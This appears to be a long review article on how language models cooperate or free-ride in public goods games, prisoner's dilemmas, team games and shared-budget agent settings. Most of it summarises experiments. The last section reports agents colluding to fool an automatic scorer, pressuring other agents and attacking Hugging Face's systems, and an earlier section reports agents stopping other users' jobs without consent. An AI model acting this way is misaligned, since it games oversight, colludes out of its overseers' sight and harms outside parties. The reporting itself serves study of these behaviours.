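Some models contribute almost everything round after round, while others soon stop. In two studies of models from 2024 and 2025, reasoning models usually contributed less than ordinary ones. Newer models tend to free-ride in a one-off game whether or not they reason first, but many cooperate when free-riding has consequences. Reasoning by itself seems to matter less than the training and instructions that come with it. None of these studies made the last rounds of a public goods game pay more, and few told the models when the game would end.

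### Groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every copy received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pool, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Only one of the groups had a second stage, in which members saw what everyone had contributed and could reward or punish one another. A reward token cost the giver 1 and added 1 to the recipient's payoff, while a punishment token cost 1 and took away 3. Players in both groups received another 20 tokens for this stage and kept whatever they didn't spend.

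If all seven copies are in the same group, the marginal return is 1.6/7, or about 0.23. Each copy earns 52 tokens in a round if they all contribute everything and 40 if none of them contributes. The marginal return is higher in smaller groups, reaching 0.8 in a group of two. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. Punishment creates another dilemma, because the whole group gains if a free-rider starts contributing, but only the punisher pays for the punishment.

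| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
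| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four are ordinary models and the other five are reasoning models or settings. People contributed an average of 18.3 in the experiment that inspired this one (Gürerk et al., 2006).

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. The ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative" and kept their contributions high. o1-mini was "increasingly defecting". It left the group with sanctions, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about 10 tokens. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched back and forth between contributing and free-riding.

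Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. Among the three versions of o3-mini, however, the average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high. This isn't strong evidence that more reasoning increases cooperation, because the high-effort figure comes from a single unstable run, as does the figure for o1-preview. Still, the o3-mini results make it hard to conclude that cooperation declines steadily with more reasoning.

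Models that contributed more didn't always earn more. Rewards only move tokens between players, but each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four. A group that never punished would earn 40 tokens per player plus 0.6 times its average contribution. GPT-4o earned almost exactly that. GPT-4o Mini would have earned about 49 tokens without punishment but earned 41, less than o1-preview. o3-mini at high effort would have earned about 47 but earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished at all. People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

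All the models had to give a reason for each decision, so the ordinary ones also reasoned a little in writing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify these reasons. The increasingly cooperative models mentioned encouraging cooperation in 92 per cent of their contribution decisions, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini. In about another 28 per cent of its decisions, o1-mini mentioned benefiting from others' contributions, which the cooperative models almost never did.

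The prompts gave the number of the current round but not the total, so o1-mini can't have been reasoning backward from round 15. Its contributions also didn't follow the usual pattern of rising with the multiplier. In single runs with other multipliers, it contributed 4.0 tokens at 1.2 and only 1.4 at 2.5, even though each contributed token returned the most at 2.5. Llama contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens at all three multipliers. The models in Huynh and colleagues' three-player game did contribute more as the multiplier rose.

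### The same decision with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested more directly whether reasoning changes a model's choice. The title comes from a 2012 study in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than those who took their time, though later studies of people have had mixed results.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a single public goods game in a group of four. Each player could contribute 100 points or keep them. The pool was doubled, so each contributed point returned half a point to every player. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps first, it contributed about 60 per cent less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 trials. Asking it to review its first answer lowered cooperation by a similar amount. One five-step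 answer compared the consequences of contributing and keeping the points, and its final considerations were uncertainty and self-interest.

The second experiment compared five pairs of models in six games. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
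| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 100 / 0 | 64 / 0 |

All five reasoning versions also gave away less in a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of its 100 points to give to someone else. With reasoning, Qwen3-30B gave a tenth instead of half.

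The other three games measured whether a model would give up points to punish unfair behaviour, and the results were mixed. In one, the model watched one player take points from another and could then punish the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished in all 100, slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, so training may explain some of the difference between them. The experimenters could turn thinking on or off in both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B. Turning it on eliminated cooperation in one of these models and hardly changed it in the other. DeepSeek-V3 is another exception because it rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

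In the third experiment, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, with 100 runs for each possible mix. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points in total, groups of only o1 gained 740, and each o1 added to a group lowered its total. These figures seem to exclude the points players started each round with, because a group that always contributed would gain 4,000.

In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners, at least in the early rounds. If three players contribute and one doesn't, the free-rider finishes the round with 250 points and the others with 150. This advantage shrank as GPT-4o contributed less and less. o1 contributed slightly more when it played with GPT-4o than with copies of itself, but in evenly mixed groups cooperation still fell from 58 per cent to below 50. The models didn't know which round would be the last, so this decline was probably a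 response to free-riding rather than to the approaching end of the game.

### Newer models and ways to make cooperation pay

Developers have long since replaced the models that produced these results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and kept GPT-4o for comparison. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points.

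In the one-off versions, all the newer models defected almost every time, including the version of Gemini without reasoning, which had to answer without any explanation. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games but only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. That game had the same marginal return as Li and Shirado's, in which GPT-4o had contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly. Tewolde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason in writing first and told it to pursue its own points, which probably explains most of the gap. They suggest that ordinary models may now defect because developers train them on written reasoning, as they do reasoning models.

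Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in ways that can make cooperation rational even for a selfish player:

- With **repetition**, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and see the last three rounds.
- With **reputation**, players change partners every round but see how a new partner has behaved. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
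- With **mediation**, players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose published plan depends on how many of them do so.
- With **contracts**, players can agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

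| Version of the games | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. All but the simpler form of reputation do so under the same strict standard, and the simpler form does so under a weaker one. The models therefore made much better use of some arrangements than of others. Reputation was less effective when models had more information about other players' pasts. Contracts produced the highest average, but the models didn't benefit equally. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned if everyone had just cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous.

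When the models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own payoffs and what rational players would do. Reasoning about self-interest led them to defect in the one-off games and often to cooperate in the modified ones.

Making the last round worth more would affect these arrangements differently. In the public goods game here, a player earns 1.5 points if all three contribute, 2 by free-riding on two contributors, and 1 if nobody contributes. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an 80 per cent chance of another round isn't enough to protect cooperation in a round worth five times as much as the later ones. A contract doesn't rely on future rounds, so contributing would remain the better choice in a last round worth five times as much if a free-rider had to give the others more than 2.5 points. Nobody appears to have tested this with language models.

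### Long histories

Repetition helps only if players can see what happened before, but a longer record doesn't always make models more cooperative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven open models in four social dilemmas lasting up to 500 rounds. The models knew that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one and had instructions to aim for high long-term rewards. The experimenters varied how many past rounds appeared in the prompt. In the public goods game, three copies of a model cooperated at these rates:

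| Model | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |

Across the four games, Liu and colleagues found that longer histories harmed cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, the cooperation rate stayed at 95 per cent or higher.

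When a model is given a long history, a defection stays in its prompt for many rounds, and each retaliation adds another. To test whether the content of the history or just its length was reducing cooperation, the experimenters kept 80 rounds in the prompt of a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the drop was due mainly to the content of the history, not its length.

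Written reasoning often made the problem worse. When shown 80 past rounds, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the trust game if it gave only its decision, but cooperated 7 per cent of the time if it reasoned first. This is the most extreme case, because Liu and colleagues chose the game in which each model had the most trouble. In the public goods game, the same model always contributed when it reasoned in writing.

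They then trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 past rounds visible, this training raised its cooperation in the public goods game from 50 to almost 100 per cent, and also raised it in the three games that weren't in the training examples. The model still reasoned before each move, so more cooperation didn't require less reasoning. But 98 per cent of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate as much as to look ahead. It would need to be tested against a persistent free-rider, or in a final round, to show whether it can tell when cooperation no longer benefits it.

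### Large groups

A player in a large group has less influence on the others and, unless the multiplier grows with the group, gets back less from its own contribution. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 by having models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing a move each round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for a selfish one.

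The models followed these instructions. The programs for the public goods game were tested against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents. Claude's and GPT's group-minded programs contributed about two-thirds of the time, and Gemini's contributed 39 per cent of the time. The selfish programs contributed between 8 and 14 per cent of the time. Gemini's selfish programs contributed more often than the other two models' in every round except the last, when they were slightly more likely to defect.

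Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In groups of four, 40 per cent of users ended up with group-minded strategies, and the population achieved 65 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. In groups of 64, only 11 per cent did, and the population achieved 4 per cent of the possible gain.

In the simulation with small groups, some groups happened to contain only cooperators and did well enough for others to copy them. The incentives also changed with group size, because the multiplier was always 2 and the marginal return was therefore 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. This makes it impossible to say how much of the collapse came from group size itself. Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games had the opposite outcome when successful models spread, but they had only two or three players, who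 could respond quickly to a defector.

Defection in the last round isn't always bad for the group. In one of the other games, players harvested from a shared resource that grew back between rounds. The group earned most if everyone held back for 19 rounds and then took as much as possible in the twentieth, when there was no future harvest to protect.

### When the last contribution decides the outcome

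In a collective-risk dilemma, a group has to collect a certain amount or risk losing everything. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reached 120 units, players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with probability p. Each player's fair share was 20 units, or 2 per round. Reaching the target is best for the group only if p is above one half.

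Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more than its fair share. The other four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed about their fair share at every risk above zero. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, when a contribution could only lower its own payoff and help no one. With a neutrally worded prompt, Claude contributed 18 units at zero risk and Gemini contributed 20. When the prompt added that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude's contributions fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok still contributed 37.

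Several models could correctly identify which of two plans had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, yet hardly changed how much they contributed. High contributions in this game are therefore weak evidence that a model has weighed the risk.

Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. Its groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, although they would have succeeded every time if each player had repeated its previous move. Unlike defection in an ordinary endgame, withholding the last payment was often a mistake even for a selfish player. If everyone has paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, each player has 22 left and the pool is 12 short. If the other five pay again, a player who pays keeps 20 units for certain, while one who doesn't keeps 22 with probability 1 − p. Paying is better on average when p exceeds 1/11.

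Qwen skipped the last payment equally often whether or not the group needed it, so it seems to have been reacting to the round number. A player could also stop for a strategic reason, because if it expects others to stop paying, the target is out of reach. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen player did so in only 11 of 30 games. An experiment with a larger payoff in the last round would have to distinguish a habit of stopping in the last round from a calculated betrayal.

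### Reasoning, training and instructions

Turning reasoning on eliminated Qwen3-30B's contributions but barely affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-off games with or without reasoning. Reasoning can therefore end cooperation in some models but not all, and others free-ride even without it.

Training can also lower contributions, even when the reasoning format stays the same. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after learning to imitate example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. At every stage, the models wrote a reason before choosing. In a public goods game with 40 past rounds visible, the untuned models contributed 57 to 60 per cent of the time, whatever the marginal return. The fully trained models contributed 42 per cent of the time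 at a marginal return of 0.8 and 31 per cent at 0.4.

Most of the change in cooperation levels was already present after the models had learned from example answers, before the reward training. So was most of the effect of long histories. Showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation across six games by about 1 percentage point in the untuned models, 8 points after they had learned from example answers and 11 after the reward training.

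The trained models may have understood the games better. An untuned model that contributes at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs may be choosing almost at random rather than being generous. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) provides some evidence that reasoning improves understanding. In a harmony game, where cooperation is the better choice for each player as well as for the group, the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models didn't. In the main game, the reasoning models gave more weight to their partner's strategy than the non-reasoning models did, but they differed from one another in the last round.

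Some evidence also suggests that more capable models defect less. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a short online post, describes a tournament in which more than 100 models played about 10,000 repeated games. Within a model series, larger models defected less than smaller ones. The models that defected most didn't necessarily win most often. GLM-4.5 cooperated a great deal and still finished in the top 15, partly by persuading its opponents.

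This result deserves some weight because the tournament covered so many models, but a hundred models form almost 5,000 pairs, which leaves about two games per pair. Size is also a different variable from reasoning, since a larger model may calculate better without writing anything down, and its developers may have trained it differently. The tournament therefore counts against the idea that greater ability generally makes models selfish, but it doesn't contradict the experiments that turned reasoning on and off.

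The most plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the choice that suits its goal, while training and instructions have more influence on what that goal is and how far ahead the model looks. This would explain why models that reason about their own payoffs defect in a one-off game but cooperate under a good contract. It also fits the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept contributing when it had more time to think. It fits the results from the longest histories less well, because written reasoning there sometimes led models into cycles of retaliation that left everyone worse off.

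### Shared resources at work

Agents also share resources outside such games, where nobody gives them a table of payoffs. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each worked for a different user. In one setting, the users were 4 to 16 researchers with jobs to run overnight and a shared budget too small to run them all. The agents could message one another and had to decide which jobs mattered most. The experimenters compared them with a single coordinator agent that served all the researchers.

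Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved 12 per cent. The coordinators achieved 64 and 32 per cent respectively. Without messages, the teams achieved only 7 and 2 per cent.

Inactivity seems to have been a bigger problem than greed. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 82 to 25 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' jobs without their consent about four to seven times in each run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results than runs without it, so conduct that looks uncooperative towards one user could still help the group.

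The teams also did worse than a coordinator when they shared a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for merging code. In the clinic, patients' agents had to find urgent appointments in a full schedule. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. The instructions told agents to book a visit that day and to act on second-hand information.

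In the shared-budget setting, the most effective remedy was adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. When this agent was told to rank the jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

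## What changes when teams play against teams?

If the members of each team make one joint choice, as they do by voting in the Red-Black game, the teams play an ordinary two-player dilemma. If members decide separately, they can free-ride on one another, which creates a second dilemma inside each team. In *Intergroup conflict*, Bornstein calls games with conflict both within and between groups "team games". In some of these games, cooperating with one's own team leaves everyone worse off, so a high cooperation rate is not necessarily good.

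### Two teams of three

Suppose two teams of three play against each other, and every player has 10 tokens. A player earns 1 point for each token they keep. A contributed token gives 0.5 points to each member of the contributor's team, including the contributor, and takes 0.5 points from each rival.

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 point and gets 0.5 back, a net loss of 0.5. The player's team has a net gain of 0.5, because its members receive 1.5 points in total for that 1 point. The rivals lose 1.5, so the six players together lose 1 point.

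| Who contributes everything | Each member of team A | Each member of team B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Team A only | 15 | −5 |
| Both teams | 0 | 0 |

The game between the teams is a prisoner's dilemma in which contributing is the aggressive move. Inside team A, if two members contribute and the third holds back, the third gets 20 points and the contributors get 10 each, provided team B stays out. *Is there prejudice from thin air?* uses a game with the same proportions for human players. A player can keep a token and get 20 Swedish kronor, or contribute it, which brings each team member 10 and costs each rival 10.

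*"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) calls this the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Its cooperation rate is hard to interpret because, if nobody contributes, the teams may have made peace or the members of each team may be free-riding.

An experiment with 120 students separated these two explanations. Goren and Bornstein, in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, had teams of three play 60 rounds without knowing how many there would be. When teammates couldn't talk, students contributed in 25 per cent of their decisions, and the rate fell gradually as they learned that contributing didn't pay. When teammates could talk before each round, the average was 63 per cent, but in four of the ten sessions both teams eventually stopped contributing. In three, both teams approached full contribution,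 which was the worst outcome for everyone, and the other three sessions stayed in between.

People who contribute seem to want to help their team more than they want to hurt the other one. Weisel and Böhm describe an earlier experiment in which contributions were about 30 per cent when helping the team always harmed the rivals. When players could also help their team without harming the rivals, contributions to the harmful pool fell to about 6 per cent. Weisel and Böhm found a similar reluctance to do harm among football fans and supporters of political parties, except towards groups with opposing moral convictions.

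The effect of an end-game multiplier depends on which payoffs it applies to. Multiplying every payoff in the round, including kept tokens, preserves both dilemmas. Tripling only the gain to the contributor's team means that each contributed token earns its owner 1.5 points, so contributing becomes the selfish choice, as it does with any multiplier above 2. If the harm to rivals stays at 0.5, full contribution by both teams now gives everyone 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody contributes, and selfishness no longer conflicts with the common good. If the harm triples too, full contribution still leaves everyone with nothing, but selfish players now have a reason to contribute even without loyalty to their team.

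No published experiment appears to have tested language models in this game. The nearest is a public goods game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). Each model divides 10 tokens between itself, a pool for its own group of four and a pool for all ten players in both groups. The first pool doubles contributions and the second multiplies them by 1.5, so a token returns 0.5 to its contributor from the group pool and 0.15 from the general one. Neither pool harms anyone, and the group pool creates more points in total, so contributing to it both favours a model's own group and is the most efficient choice overall. The design therefore can't show whether models would help their team at the expense of others.

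### Training exercises with bonus rounds

Negotiation teachers have long used games whose last round carries the most points. The best known is "Win as Much as You Can", which the Program on Negotiation's *Practice taking risks* describes as ten quick rounds for four players, who may confer only before rounds 5, 8 and 10. Aaron's *Wall Street Game* (2024) is an adaptation with published rules. Each player puts down an X or a Y card, with these results:

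| Cards played | Each Y player | Each X player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Y | +10 | – |
| 3 Y, 1 X | −10 | +30 |
| 2 Y, 2 X | −20 | +20 |
| 1 Y, 3 X | −30 | +10 |
| 4 X | – | −10 |

A player earns 20 or 30 points more by choosing X than Y, whatever the other three do, but four X players do worse than four Y players, so the game is a social dilemma. Round 5 counts threefold, round 8 fivefold and round 10 tenfold, as in the Red-Black game. If all four players always choose Y, they finish with 250 points each. If one of them switches to X in round 10, that player finishes with 450 and the others with 50 each.

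Because the last round pays more, players who betray early again lose points. Against three grim-trigger players, a player who starts defecting in round 8 finishes with 130 points, and one who starts in round 5 finishes with −50. Defecting scores higher than steady cooperation only if it starts in the last round.

Aaron (2023) recommends in the game's teaching note that lawyers place the large stakes of a real deal in its middle stages rather than at the end. The arithmetic supports this. If rounds 5 and 10 swapped multipliers, a last-round betrayal would gain 60 points instead of 200. A player who betrayed in round 5, which would then have the tenfold multiplier, would finish with 230 points, less than if they had cooperated throughout.

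Aaron's account of how students play comes from years of teaching, not from a controlled experiment. Some students, who are textbook reputation builders, say they played Y for four rounds to look trustworthy and then proposed a pact they meant to break in round 10. Others break a pact earlier because they have fallen behind and feel entitled to catch up, a motive the theory of selfish players leaves out.

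Teams can replace the individual players. In MWI's *Make as Much As You Can* (2021), teams of three or four agree on an X or a Y and play eight rounds against three other teams. *Using the Red-Blue Exercise to Facilitate Learning About Complex Systems* (Simpson, 2000) describes a version for two teams of about six. Here red is the cooperative choice, unlike in the Red-Black game. Both teams gain 1 point if both choose red and lose 1 if both choose blue. If they differ, the team that chose blue gains 2 and the team that chose red loses 2. The last two of the seven rounds count double, and representatives may meet after rounds 2 and 5 if both teams agree.

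Simpson's teams only have to avoid a negative score, which takes most of the danger out of the last round. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, each team has 7 points and can lose at most 4 in the last round, so even a betrayed team succeeds. Yet Simpson reports that groups seldom achieve the goal. They usually choose blue early to avoid being beaten, come to distrust each other and often decline to meet. Because of the double rounds, full cooperation after four rounds of mutual blue still brings both teams to +1, but after five it brings them only to −1. The exercise therefore usually fails in the early rounds, long before any team can exploit the more valuable last round.

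No one appears to have published a run of Aaron's game or Simpson's with language models. The Red-Black game can't show free-riding inside a team, because each team made a single choice.

### Does competition between teams make models more cooperative?

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory about people: that repeated interaction and competition between groups sustain cooperation together, though neither does so reliably alone. They used three small open models with a reasoning mode, Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with the same payoffs in every round, under three conditions:

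- With **repeated interaction only**, there were no teams, and every player met every other in 15 matches.
- With **group competition only**, two teams of three played nine matches, all against rivals.
- In the **combined** condition, the same two teams played 15 matches, against teammates as well as rivals.

Players could leave a match after any round and had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament. Every five rounds, the model wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it. The prompts labelled the options "action a" and "action b". Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model. They measured the cooperation rate over all rounds and in the first round of each match, when the prompt did not identify the opponent.

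| Model and measure | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3, first rounds | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4, first rounds | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito, first rounds | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition on both measures, as the theory predicts. The evidence for first rounds is weaker because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Contrary to the theory, Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals, and in the combined condition it treated teammates and rivals similarly. Cogito also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play, so Tonini and Galke suspect its choices came from built-in habits rather than strategy.

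The results for the other two models have a simpler explanation than the theory. Tonini and Galke changed the stated goal along with the tournament. They told players to seek the highest personal score in the first condition, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect. (A payoff table elsewhere in the paper has different numbers, but it is also a prisoner's dilemma.) A model that followed its instructions would therefore cooperate with teammates, and teammates played each other only in the third, combined condition.

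Six of the 15 matches in that condition were between teammates. If all matches lasted equally long, Phi-4 could have averaged 43 per cent by cooperating 88 per cent of the time with teammates and still only 13 per cent with rivals. Competition may therefore not have made the model any more cooperative towards rivals, and Tonini and Galke find that most of the increase came from matches between teammates.

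In the combined condition, two of every player's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating in the first round was a reasonable gamble for a player who cared about the team's score. That makes the first-round figures less surprising, even though players didn't know whether they were facing a teammate. The match could also continue after that round, so these weren't one-off encounters, although the paper calls them that. A tournament with teams but only a personal goal, or with the combined goal throughout, would show how much of the effect came from the instructions.

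### Why models favour their own group

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) uses much larger experiments to separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of what its members have done. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the basic design, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and an outsider. It then made one-off divisions that differed in a single respect, such as whether the prompt showed the group names or the record of earlier rounds. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the groupmate minus those given to the outsider.

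The size of the group names' effect depended on whether the model could keep points for itself. When GPT-4.1 Mini had to give all the points away, the names alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism, and the history added only 0.4. When it could keep some, the names produced 1.8 points and the history added 3.8. When models could keep points, history increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers with the same group name.

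Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted ones. The table shows the favouritism that some of the models displayed when group labels were hidden and agents could keep points. In the scripted history for the last column, groups generally favoured their own members, but the agent's groupmate had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy groupmate, generous outsider |
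|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Chen concludes that the models conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group, unless they can follow an individual's record and it suggests acting differently. The reversal in the third column strongly supports this, because fixed loyalty to one's own side could not produce it. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, as it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

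A model can easily appear to have no tendency to conform, as GPT-6 Astra did in the unscripted games. It split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but all the agents started that way, so each saw only even splits and had nothing else to conform to.

In these divisions, a point given is worth exactly a point to the recipient, so generosity never increases the total and the divisions are not social dilemmas. If the finding also holds in team games, though, the low-paying early rounds would matter a great deal, because by the last round, which pays more, each member would already have seen how teammates behave. For some models, two rounds of history were enough to produce the full effect. The size of the stakes may matter less, since GPT-4.1 Mini's favouritism stayed in proportion when the amount to divide ranged from 4 to 100 points. But that test changed the size of single decisions and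 didn't put a large one after several small ones.

Chen also scripted five more rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the rest went along. Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models then gave much less even to groupmates who had taken no part, and mostly kept the points instead of giving them to the other group. A public reprimand of the two culprits by the rest of the group restored more goodwill than an apology or repayment. GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism in round 30 was 2.3 if nothing followed the mistreatment, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. A team that quarrels early could thus recover in time for a heavily weighted round, but a betrayal in the last round leaves no time for repair.

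The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. Chen limits the stronger claim about history to nine more capable models, for which it held under all four wordings.

### Agents that gave up their own task

News reports in November 2026 suggested that agents had gone further and sacrificed themselves for a group. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to help others. The cases come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, had examined a July incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to work separately on cybersecurity tasks, found a way to exchange messages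 and began looking together for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

According to METR, progress often depended on agents that risked failing their own task to gain information for the "collective". Some ended or broke their own runs in the process. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressing them hard to take part.

i24NEWS reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents too ready to agree with others, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or their training may have rewarded success as a group. Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and the incident can't decide between them, because nobody varied the conditions.

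It is also unclear how much the agents gave up by helping. A game's rules set in advance how much a player loses by helping, but these agents had only their own beliefs about how the scorer worked. In one message, a recruiter argued that the recipient had already spoiled its chance of a valid score and so had nothing to lose. Many of the tasks were impossible anyway. An agent near the end of its budget also had less to lose than one that had just started, whereas with an end-game multiplier, players give up the most by cooperating at the end.

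The incident does resemble the game between two teams of three in one respect, because in both, agents helped their own group at the expense of outsiders. The same joint effort to fool the scorer led about 700 of the agents to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

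## Does the story told around the game change who defects?

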